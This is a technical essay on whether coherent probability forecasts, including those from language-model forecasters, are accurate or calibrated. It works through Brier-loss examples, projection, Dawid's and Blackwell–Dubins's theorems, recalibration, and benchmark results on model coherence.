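| Vote, bill passes | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.784 |

The coherent set nearest to the original forecasts by ordinary distance scores worse than the original if the bill passes. Ordinary distance always counts a change in the conditional forecast in full, but the score counts it only when there is a vote. One alternative is to drop the conditional question, project the two unconditional forecasts, and divide the probability of passage by the probability of a vote to get a coherent conditional forecast. This restores the guarantee for the unconditional pair, but it ignores any information in the system's original conditional forecast. In this example the unconditional pair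 (0.5, 0.4) is already coherent, so projection would leave it unchanged and the conditional forecast would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

Infinitely many conditional forecasts cause a further difficulty. Schervish and colleagues describe an event with a probability of 0.5 overall but 1 given each of infinitely many conditions, exactly one of which must come true. Every finite selection of these forecasts is coherent, because the underlying probabilities add up properly over finite collections of events. But the complete list has a total Brier loss of 0.25 if the event happens and 1.25 if it doesn't. Changing every forecast to 0.75 lowers these losses to 0.125 and 1.125, so the complete list is dominated. This problem cannot arise in any actual test of a forecaster, because a test can contain only finitely many questions.

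## How can forecasts be perfectly coherent and still be bad?

Coherence only requires forecasts to be consistent with one another. Any probability distribution over the atoms (the most specific possible outcomes) meets this requirement, so a forecaster can obey every law of probability and still be wrong about the world.

Andrews and Sarkar sorted a stock's next-day return into four bins: a big fall (more than one standard deviation), a small fall, a small rise, and a big rise (at least one standard deviation). Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, in that order. Five forecasters each answer four questions, one for each bin.

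| Forecaster | Forecasts | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true probabilities | (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10) | 0 | 0.165 |
| Overstates each by 0.05 | (0.15, 0.45, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.05 | 0.1675 |
| Gives equal probabilities | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Swaps big and small moves | (0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40) | 0 | 0.255 |
| Is certain of a big fall | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.45 |

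Each loss is an average over the four questions and includes 0.165 that no forecaster can remove. Ranking the five forecasters by arbitrage profit would put the second most accurate one last and leave the other four tied.

### Any distribution over the atoms will pass

The forecaster who swaps big and small moves assigns the right four probabilities to the wrong bins. The logic of the questions can't reveal this mistake, because exactly one of the four outcomes will happen however the bins are labelled.

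Two 0.4s and two 0.1s can go into the four bins in six ways. One has the minimum expected loss of 0.165, four have 0.21, and the complete swap has 0.255. Choosing among the six at random gives an average expected loss of 0.21, which is worse than giving every bin a probability of 0.25.

Asking more questions about the same bins doesn't make the error detectable by a coherence check. Four bins generate 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "the stock rises" or "anything but a big fall". If the forecaster who swapped the moves calculates all 14 probabilities from the swapped distribution, they are coherent with one another, but the expected loss on the 14 questions is 0.291, compared with 0.189 under the true distribution.

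If the big fall happens, the forecaster who was certain of it has no loss, while the forecaster with the true probabilities has a loss of 0.285. The theorem of Predd and colleagues implies that, for any two different coherent sets of forecasts, each has a lower total loss than the other in at least one outcome. Each also has the lowest expected loss in a world whose true probabilities match it. So if a test ranked one coherent set above another using only the forecasts and their logical relations, the ranking would be wrong in some possible world.

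Andrews reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of rational choice. De Finetti's theorem implies that if a model's answers pass the full check, no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational. But he warns that passing establishes only this, and that the distribution behind the answers could still be arbitrary or terrible.

### In what sense accuracy requires coherence

True probabilities are always coherent, so only a coherent forecaster can reach the lowest possible expected loss. But incoherent forecasts can still be good. The forecaster who overstates each probability by 0.05 does better than nearly every coherent forecaster.

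That forecaster's answers are a straight-line distance of 0.1 from the true probabilities, so a coherent set of answers is more accurate in expectation only if it lies within 0.1 of the truth. The coherent region for four bins is a tetrahedron with a volume of 1/3. A ball of radius 0.1 around the true probabilities fits inside it and has a volume of about 0.0042, so only about 1.3% of the coherent region is more accurate than this incoherent set.

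Coherence still excludes many bad forecasts. Someone who picks four independent numbers between 0 and 1 at random has an average expected loss of 0.333 on these questions, while someone who picks at random from the coherent region averages 0.225. But the random coherent forecaster still does worse than the one who says 0.25 every time.

Incoherence also sets a minimum for a forecaster's error. The true probabilities lie in the coherent region, and the arbitrage profit is the distance from the forecasts to that region, so at least one forecast must be wrong by at least the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar measured a mean arbitrage profit of 0.1994 on the 14 events for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of their 15 models. The largest error among its 14 forecasts must have averaged at least that much. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, the minimum is only 0.0021, but the arbitrage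 profit doesn't set a maximum for either model's error.

### How much of the error projection can remove

How much projection helps depends on the direction of the error. Write *p* for the forecasts, *q* for their projection and *t* for the true probabilities. When the relations between the questions are equations, such as "these four sum to 1", the coherent region is flat. As long as no forecast runs into the limits of 0 and 1, the squared error then splits exactly:

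$$\|p-t\|^2=\|p-q\|^2+\|q-t\|^2.$$

Projection removes ‖*p* − *q*‖², the part of the error that comes from *p* being outside the coherent region. A coherence check can't detect the remaining part, ‖*q* − *t*‖², because *q* and *t* are both inside the region.

Two forecasters can be equally incoherent but have very different amounts of hidden error. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10). If the first forecaster answers (0.15, 0.45, 0.45, 0.15), the answers sum to 1.2, and projection subtracts 0.05 from each, which gives the true probabilities. If the second answers (0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.45), the sum is also 1.2, but the same subtraction gives (0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40), which has the high and low probabilities swapped. The second forecaster's squared error falls only from 0.37 to 0.36.

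If the errors are random, we can calculate in advance what share of the squared error projection is likely to remove. Suppose each forecast equals the true probability plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors for an event and its negation are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the two forecasts sum to 1 + *e*₁ + *e*₂. Projection subtracts (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 from each, leaving errors of (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2 and (*e*₂ − *e*₁)/2. This halves the expected total squared error, from 2σ² to σ².

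In general, noise of this kind spreads its expected squared error evenly over the *n* directions in which forecasts on *n* questions can move. If *d* of those directions stay inside the coherent region, projecting the forecasts onto that region removes (*n* − *d*)/*n* of the expected squared error.

| Questions | Number of questions | Directions left free | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
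| Ten unrelated events | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ten-way partition | 10 | 9 | 1/10 |
| Four-way partition | 4 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Event and its negation | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All 14 events from four atoms | 14 | 3 | 11/14 |
| Ten wordings of one question | 10 | 1 | 9/10 |

Forecasts for a ten-way partition have to satisfy only one equation, that they sum to 1, so nine-tenths of the squared error remains after projection. Projection removes much more of the error from forecasts for the 14 events built from four atoms, because those events overlap. Each atom belongs to seven of them, so the forecaster in effect estimates its probability many times over, and projection combines the estimates. With a typical error of 0.1 per forecast, the average squared error would fall from 0.01 to about 0.002. Some error remains because the four atom probabilities have to sum to 1 but can otherwise vary, which leaves three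 of them free.

Projection reduces error less when the relation is only that one event is no more likely than another. For example, winning by at least 5% is no more likely than winning by at least 1%, so projection changes the two forecasts only if noise has put them in the wrong order. It removes at most a quarter of the expected error, and it reaches that maximum only when the two true probabilities are equal.

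These shares are of the squared error against the true probabilities. A measured Brier loss also includes uncertainty that nobody can remove, so the measured improvement is smaller. In Kotawala's experiments, for example, projection lowered the average loss by 5.5%. The shares also depend on the errors being independent. An error common to the forecasts may lie entirely inside the region, in which case projection removes none of it, even with all 14 questions.

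### Uninformative, dogmatic, stale and biased forecasts

Bad coherent forecasts differ in what has gone wrong, and therefore in what would expose them.

An *uninformative* forecaster gives the same answer whatever the evidence. The simplest example is a forecaster who assigns equal probability to every atom. Another is one who quotes the historical frequency of each bin for every stock on every day. Historical frequencies may be quite accurate on average, but they don't help someone who wants to know which stocks are about to move. Equal probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided into bins, so they aren't a neutral way to express ignorance. With four bins, they give the stock a 50% chance of staying within one standard deviation. If the examiner merges the big fall and the big rise into one bin, equal probabilities for the resulting three bins are still coherent, but they raise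 that chance to 67%.

A *dogmatic* forecaster is certain of one atom. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is sure that all stocks will rise by precisely 150%. That person can answer any question with a 0 or a 1 and never contradict themselves. In the four-bin example, they would be certain of a big rise and have an expected loss of 0.45, or an infinite expected loss under the logarithmic score. A model that had memorised the actual outcomes would also have an arbitrage profit of zero, as Andrews and Sarkar note, so a coherence check would not distinguish it from the dogmatic forecaster.

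*Stale* forecasts were once good but are now out of date. Suppose a company announces that it will publish its earnings tomorrow, and the true probabilities change from (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). A forecaster who misses the announcement keeps the old answers. Their expected loss rises from 0.165 to 0.255, while their arbitrage profit stays at zero. Kato points out that no audit without outcomes can detect this kind of change, because the forecasts haven't changed.

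Language models are prone to relying on outdated information because their training data end at a cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues warn that a stronger model may have a worse Brier loss than a weaker one if the stronger model's data end earlier. Its forecasts can still be coherent, since they can all reflect the same outdated information.

Updating stale forecasts can even make them less coherent. If the forecaster hears enough about the earnings to raise the chance of a big fall from 0.1 to 0.4, but doesn't revisit the other three questions, the answers become (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The expected loss falls from 0.255 to 0.2325, but the arbitrage profit rises from 0 to 0.075. Someone who looked only at the coherence check would think the forecaster had got worse.

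Finally, a *shared bias* shifts every answer in the same direction. An optimistic forecaster might answer from the distribution (0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.25), which puts the chance of a rise at 70% when it is really 50%. The expected loss on the four bins is 0.1775. No single answer looks unreasonable, and all 14 are coherent because they come from the same distribution.

Biased forecasts stay coherent only if the bias affects the forecaster's picture of the world. A habit that affects the reported numbers directly is usually easy to catch. For example, a forecaster who is drawn towards 70% on every question might raise the probabilities of both an event and its negation from 50% to 60%, so the pair would sum to 120%. Andrews and Sarkar produced a similar effect by adding a note to each question saying that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". This was one of the two notes that most increased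 GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit.

### Answering 50% to every question

A forecaster who says 50% every time passes seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues. They mention only three of the seven: negation, paraphrase and "expected evidence", which compares a probability with the average of two conditional ones. The table compares this forecaster, on all ten checks, with one who treats each basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin. P, Q and R stand for the probabilities of three events.

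| Check | Requirement | Constant 50% | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | P and not-P sum to 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| PARAPHRASE | Two wordings get equal probabilities | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| CONSEQUENCE | If P implies Q, P is at most Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| ANDOR | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
| AND | (P and Q) is at least P + Q − 1 and at most the smaller of the two | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
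| OR | (P or Q) is at least the larger of the two and at most P + Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| BUT | (P or Q) = P + (Q without P) | **0.5 ≠ 1** | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| COND | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | **0.25 ≠ 0.5** | 0.25 = 0.25 |
| CONDCOND | P × (Q given P) × (R given both) = all three | **0.125 ≠ 0.5** | 0.125 = 0.125 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | P = average of P given Q and P given not-Q, weighted by Q | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 |

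The three failures are not close. For COND, Paleka and colleagues derive an exact formula for their logarithmic measure. With *x* for the probability of P, *y* for Q given P, and *z* for both, the violation is

$$-2\log\!\left(\sqrt{xyz}+\sqrt{(1-xy)(1-z)}\right).$$

Putting 0.5 in all three places gives 0.07, seven times the 0.01 threshold for failing a check. Similar calculations give about 0.17 for BUT and 0.19 for CONDCOND. A set of checks without these three would not catch the constant forecaster.

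The fair-coin forecaster passes every coherence check. It assigns the same coin to two equivalent questions, or to two questions where one implies the other, and calculates the remaining answers by multiplying and adding halves. A language model could do this by detecting the words "and", "or" and "given" in a question, without knowing anything about its subject. On the plain questions, the coin forecaster always gives 0.5, so its Brier loss is 0.25, the same as the constant forecaster's.

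Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would find it hard to pass many different consistency checks without a consistent model of the world. The coin forecaster has such a model, in which every question is a coin toss. More checks would expose it. In a race between three candidates, for example, it would give each a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. But a forecaster who then gave each candidate a third would pass again. For any list of questions, it is coherent to assign equal probability to every logically possible combination of answers, so no set of coherence checks can guarantee that a forecaster knows anything about the world.

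### Does it take effort to be consistently wrong?

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* makes a more optimistic argument, starting from the fact that few real forecasters toss coins. FutureSearch builds and ranks AI forecasting agents, and the paper analyses such agents. It says that being consistent but wrong "takes effort", because each forecast must be defensible by itself while all of them are wrong in a coordinated way. By this argument, if an agent's individual forecasts are reasonable, coherence is most of what it still has to get right.

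This is correct for independent errors because 11 of the 14 directions in which forecasts on the full set of bin events can go wrong lead out of the coherent region. If each forecast had an independent error of about 0.1, the set would typically be a straight-line distance of 0.33 from that region, and the 14 errors would be very unlikely to cancel. So when a forecaster answers all 14 questions almost coherently, as GPT-OSS-120B did, any independent errors must be small, probably a fraction of a percentage point on a typical day.

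Forecasts can share an error and still be perfectly coherent. Suppose a forecaster believes that a central bank has an 80% chance of cutting interest rates, when the true chance is 40%. The forecaster correctly thinks that house prices have a 70% chance of rising after a cut and a 30% chance otherwise. If the forecaster calculates all its other forecasts from these probabilities, they will be consistent with each other even though the 80% is wrong.

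| Event | True probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The bank cuts rates | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| House prices rise | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| At least one of the two | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The four forecasts are perfectly coherent, but all of them are too high because the forecaster reasoned carefully from one wrong belief. Their expected Brier loss is 0.319, well above the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. A less careful forecaster who estimated each probability separately might have avoided some of these errors, but the forecasts would have been less coherent.

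Whether coherent error takes effort therefore depends on where an AI system's errors come from. There is good reason to expect them to share causes, since the same model answers every question, after the same training and often after reading the same news. But a shared cause doesn't always shift a model's forecasts coherently. When Andrews and Sarkar added the note "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to their questions, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit rose significantly, which means its forecasts became less coherent rather than simply more optimistic. This result covers only one model and one kind of change to the prompt, and a bias learned in training could behave differently.

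FutureSearch limits its claim to agents whose individual forecasts are not "horrible", and excludes an agent that answers 50% to everything as "perfectly consistent and useless". The argument depends heavily on this limit. Judging whether a forecast of 80% for a rate cut is reasonable requires outcomes or outside knowledge.

FutureSearch's measure of consistency uses outside knowledge, so it can catch forecasts that would pass a logical check. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but together they imply an 87.5% chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia does invade such a country, which is absurd. A reviewing model looks for implications like this and changes the forecasts. In this case, it raises the 8% a little and lowers the 7% a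 lot.

The two forecasts look absurd because of what the reviewer knows about Austria. If the second question had been about countries that border Russia, the same two numbers with the same logical relation would have looked sensible. This kind of review can therefore expose a coherent mistake only if the reviewer doesn't share it, which is a serious limit when the reviewer is a language model trained on much the same text as the forecaster.

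## Are coherent forecasters calibrated, and calibrated forecasters coherent?

Neither coherence nor calibration guarantees the other. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time can illustrate three of the four combinations. The fourth, calibrated but incoherent, needs forecasts that change from case to case, so its example uses two sessions of a language model with different evidence about an event X.

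| Forecasts | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for heads, 0.3 for tails | Yes | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for heads, 0.5 for tails | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| One session gives X 0.8 or 0.2, the other gives not-X 0.6 or 0.4 | No | Yes | 0.20 |
| 0.6 for heads, 0.6 for tails | No | No | 0.26 |

The forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair has a loss of 0.25, when 0.21 was attainable. The examiner can see the miscalibration only by checking the questions about heads separately from those about tails. If the examiner pools them, exactly half of the events given a 50% probability happen, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that a forecaster can be calibrated on a whole list of questions and badly miscalibrated on part of it.

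Suppose that X happens half the time. One session reads a source that is right 80% of the time, and gives X a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 depending on what the source reports. The other reads a source that is right 60% of the time, and gives not-X a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. Both sessions are perfectly calibrated, but they are not coherent with each other, because their two probabilities sum to 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 or 0.6 instead of 1.

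Projection makes these forecasts coherent but no longer calibrated. When both sources point to X, projection changes the forecasts from 0.8 for X and 0.4 for not-X to 0.7 and 0.3. If the sources make mistakes independently, X happens in 86% of such cases. Projection still lowers the average loss, from 0.20 to 0.177, as the theorem guarantees. A forecaster who read both sources and combined them correctly would be coherent and calibrated, with a loss of 0.156.

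### Incoherence that calibration rules out

If a forecaster is calibrated on a question, its average forecast equals the frequency of the event. The frequencies of X and not-X sum to 1, so the average forecasts for them must too. In the two-session example, sums of 1.4 and 0.6 are equally common, as are sums of 1.2 and 0.8, so the average sum is 1. If the average sum over many cases is above or below 1, some of the forecasts must be miscalibrated, and an examiner can tell this without seeing any outcomes.

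Jev, a commercial model that its developer describes as trained for calibrated decisions, is an example of a forecaster that is both incoherent and miscalibrated. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested it on 160 items. Its probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average, or 0.38 per label. Only a third of the labels can be right, so Jev's probabilities on these questions are too high by nearly 0.05 on average, whatever the correct labels are. A bias of that size adds a small amount, at least 0.002, to the average Brier loss.

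Li and colleagues also asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, whether each label applied and whether it did not. As the model's forecast, they used the probability it gave to "yes" as the first word of its answer. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, close to the 0.288 in the two-session example. But in that example the differences above and below 1 balance out, while Qwen's sums averaged only 0.736. A forecaster calibrated on both questions could not produce that average, apart from sampling noise.

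The same reasoning applies to the four specialist components that forecast the largest AI startup IPO. Kotawala describes each of their forecasts as well calibrated. A single set of probabilities that sums to 2.50 doesn't contradict this, but the sums would have to average 1 over many such partitions.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Suppose a weather forecaster gives tomorrow's chance of rain every evening and then learns whether it rained. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that such a forecaster, if coherent, must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. Coherence here means that every forecast is the probability of rain given everything observed so far, calculated from a single probability distribution over all possible histories.

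The theorem holds for any rule an examiner uses to choose the test days, as long as the rule doesn't use the weather on the day itself. The rule could pick days with a forecast near 30%, for example, or days after rain. If it picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the difference between the average forecast and the share of rainy days, over the chosen days, tends to zero.

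The proof looks at the daily error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each error has an expected value of zero given the past. Dawid divides the error on the *n*th test day by *n* and adds up the results. Since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4, the variance of this running total never exceeds

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac1{2^2}+\tfrac1{3^2}+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}\approx 0.41.$$

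A running total with no expected drift and a bounded variance settles at a finite value with probability 1. If the errors kept averaging 0.1, the total would grow without limit, as 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) does, so the average error must shrink to zero.

These probabilities are all the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes what the forecaster believes about itself and is no evidence that the belief is true. The person who is certain that the coin is fair is also certain that half of the tosses will land heads, but 70% of them do. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and must be as certain of their own calibration as the best meteorologist is of theirs.

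Dawid thought the theorem counted against coherence as a universal standard. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. To be coherent, the forecaster must treat the results as independent tosses of a fair coin. If 80 of the first 100 days are hotter than the named temperature, the forecaster had given so many hot days a chance of less than one in a billion, but must still give even odds on day 101. Adjusting that forecast because of the poor record would be incoherent, since the forecaster already knew the record when making it. Dawid concluded that forecasters should adjust anyway, and treat their own distribution like a statistical model, which is replaced when it stops working. He admitted that this might not improve their calibration.

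Kadane was less troubled. He pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run, and that a complete distribution already fixes the response to every possible record. He also thought nobody could actually write down such a distribution.

Dawid had left open whether a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any coherent forecaster, he described a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast, so that rain follows 80% of the 30% forecasts and only 10% of the 90% forecasts. Real weather doesn't depend on forecasts in this way, so his proof rules out guaranteed calibration but doesn't show that miscalibration is likely.

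Dawid's theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Without this feedback, a coherent forecaster may not expect to be calibrated. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, considers the two rates equally likely, and has to forecast 1,000 tosses before seeing any of them. A forecast of 0.5 for every toss is coherent, but the forecaster knows that the share of heads will be close to 70% or 30%, and so expects to be miscalibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on *exchangeable* events (events whose order makes no difference to the forecaster) if and only if it regards them as independent.

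Language models are often in this position, because people may ask them hundreds of questions before any of them resolves.

### When evidence corrects a coherent forecaster

*Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (Blackwell and Dubins, 1962) shows that a coherent forecaster's probabilities approach the true ones if it gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive true probability. As the forecaster updates on what it observes, the largest gap between its probabilities and the true probabilities for future events shrinks to zero. The true probability of this convergence is 1, not merely the probability the forecaster assigns to it.

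The condition includes events that concern the whole infinite sequence, and the fair-coin forecaster fails the condition on such events. It gives a positive probability to every finite record, such as 1/1,024 for ten heads in a row. But it gives probability zero to the long-run share of heads being 70%, which is certain with this coin. It will still forecast 0.5 after a million tosses.

A small initial doubt that the coin was fair would have been enough. The table compares the fair-coin forecaster with one who is 99% sure that the coin is fair and gives the other 1% to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. It also includes an example from Dawid, a forecaster who begins by treating every long-run share of heads as equally likely. After *r* heads in *n* tosses, that forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

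| Record so far | Certain that the coin is fair | 99% sure that it is fair | All shares equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.667 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.500 | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Dawid's forecaster does not strictly meet the condition of Blackwell and Dubins, because it spreads its probability over a continuous range and so assigns zero probability to a share of exactly 70%. Its forecasts for the next toss still approach 0.7, because that is a weaker requirement than agreement about every event in the infinite future. Dawid notes that, under mild conditions, a forecaster will become calibrated if its starting beliefs cover a range of models that includes the true one.

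If no model in the range is true, the forecaster can look calibrated while missing an important pattern. Suppose each coin toss matches the previous one 80% of the time. Half of the tosses land heads overall, so Dawid's forecaster will settle near 0.5 and pass an ordinary calibration test, even though 80% of the tosses that come right after heads also land heads.

The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins also puts no limit on how long convergence takes. If the forecaster starts by giving the correct coin a probability of 1%, it needs about 56 typical tosses to reach even odds between the two coins. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 170. A language model that answers every question in a fresh session may never learn how its earlier forecasts turned out. If so, it cannot make this correction, however coherent its answers are.

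### Recalibrating questions one at a time

People often correct a miscalibrated forecaster by adjusting the probabilities it gives. If 80% of the events it forecast at 70% happen, they replace its 70% forecasts with 80%. Applying such a correction to each question separately can make coherent forecasts incoherent.

Suppose a system is underconfident on yes-or-no questions, and an analyst corrects it by doubling the log-odds of every forecast. (Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, stretches log-odds in a similar way.) A probability *p* then becomes

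$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

Squaring the odds of each forecast keeps forecasts for an event and its negation coherent. For example, 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. But it can make coherent forecasts for a three-way partition incoherent. Forecasts of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.692, 0.155 and 0.012, which sum to 0.86. Three forecasts of one third each become 0.2 each, which sum to 0.6.

With three possible candidates, this correction always pushes the sum of the three probabilities below 1. Calibrated forecasts would have sums that average 1, so the correction can't make the forecasts calibrated on all three questions. A correction that works well on yes-or-no questions can therefore be wrong for a set of questions where exactly one answer is yes.

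Correcting the forecasts for each question separately can make them incoherent, even if each correction is perfect. Suppose a system forecasts two equally common kinds of election between candidates A, B and C.

| Kind of election | Forecasts for A, B, C | How often each wins | Forecasts after recalibration | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open seat | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 |
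| Incumbent running | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.1 |

The system gives candidate A a probability of 0.5 in both kinds of election. A correction based only on this number must change it to the same value in both, so it uses the average frequency of 70%. Afterwards, the forecasts for all three questions are perfectly calibrated, but they no longer sum to 1 in either kind of election.

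Correcting the three forecasts together avoids the problem. If the analyst squares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and divides each square by the sum of the squares, the new forecasts are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. These are coherent, but the analyst would need outcomes to tell whether they are better calibrated.

Some corrections for coherence are meant to improve calibration. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* hypothesizes that language models are overconfident because they too readily accept claims about which they have little information. Its method has the model generate rival answers and state its confidence in each one separately, then divides the model's confidence in the original answer by its total confidence across all the answers. If a model gives 0.9 to its own answer and 0.6 and 0.3 to two rivals, the division lowers 0.9 to 0.5. The model's confidence in the rivals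 shows how readily it accepts claims in general, which can't be seen from its confidence in the original answer alone.

### What CoherenceBench measured

Matta and colleagues built a set of tests called CoherenceBench, which measures language models' confidence in their answers to factual questions. It has three axes:

- *Structural coherence* is agreement with the laws of probability. For example, confidence in rival answers to one question should sum to 1.
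- *Faithfulness* means that confidence stays the same when someone rewords the question or the answer.
- *Usefulness* covers calibration and discrimination.

The main experiments measured Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking's confidence by asking it to state a probability, by comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False" when it judged its own answer, and by sampling 16 answers to see what share agreed.

Matta and colleagues' most prominent result is that the model was less confident on a logically easier question 31.0% of the time. They measured this with the sampling method on two-step questions, such as "What is the birthplace of the composer of *Finlandia*?" The easier version supplies the answer to the first step and asks only for the birthplace of Jean Sibelius. Answering the full question correctly requires both steps, so they count higher confidence in the full question as a violation.

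The model's stated probabilities broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1, which left little room for a violation. For the same reason, its stated probabilities for the different answers to one question, which should add up to 1, were off by about 5 on average. That is the error we would expect if the model were almost certain of each of six incompatible answers.

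The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, because sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of confidence. If the model's answers would agree 80% of the time in the long run on both versions of a question, the full question would still get the higher estimate in about 41% of comparisons by chance. The test also assumes that the model accepts the answer it is given for the first step. A model that firmly believes Edvard Grieg composed *Finlandia* might confidently answer "Bergen" to the full question but be unsure where Sibelius came from. The test would record a violation even though the model's beliefs were coherent, if mistaken.

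Five other models had violation rates between 14% and 40%, but the reported standard errors imply that each rate was calculated from only 14 to 40 questions. Newer models may do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviated from a different coherence requirement by only about 2 percentage points on average.

Matta and colleagues conclude in their abstract that common ways of improving calibration leave structural violations unchanged, but in their detailed results, better calibration came with better coherence in one case and worse coherence in another. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step lowered its calibration error by 22% and its error on a structural test by 41%. That test compares confidence in a two-step question with the product of the confidences in its steps. The model's sensitivity to rewording, which belongs to the faithfulness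 axis, barely changed. A version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human feedback had a slightly lower calibration error than the original, but its error on the same structural test was 15% higher.

The confidence measures were also not well calibrated. In the main experiments, the typical gap between confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.25 for the sampling method and at least 0.70 for the other two. The 31% figure therefore describes a model that was both incoherent and miscalibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) provides better evidence that good calibration can hide other faults. It reports that confidence methods with good calibration or discrimination often give different results when the prompt is reworded, or fail to respond when the meaning of the answer changes. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou also try to improve coherence directly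 by penalising a model for Dutch books during training.

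## Are the more coherent AI forecasters also the more accurate ones?

In five comparisons from 2024 to 2026, the systems with more coherent answers tended to be more accurate, with overall correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9. A correlation of 0 would mean that coherence and accuracy are unrelated, and 1 would mean that they rise in step. Several comparisons use rank correlations, which depend only on how each measure orders the forecasters.

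Among the AI systems built so far, the more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. No theorem guarantees this, because perfectly coherent forecasts can be very inaccurate. How far anyone can rely on the pattern depends on why it holds.

### How incoherent are current models?

A model's coherence depends heavily on whether it sees related questions together. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, but its answers in separate sessions allowed an arbitrage profit of at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, the model's incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce.

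Most leading models now pass simple coherence checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks that compare the possible outcomes of a single event. For example, bitcoin can't be more likely to end 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. FutureSearch finds that agents built on leading models rarely fail logical checks outright. In 2024 such failures were common. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts for an event and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1, and found that OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of their questions from forecasting platforms. A failure meant an incoherence at least as bad as giving the event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

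### A pull towards 50%

One likely source of incoherence also affects accuracy. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B). The larger model in each family came closer to zero on average, but no model was fully coherent. Sums with more added than subtracted terms tended to be too high, as they are when people answer such questions.

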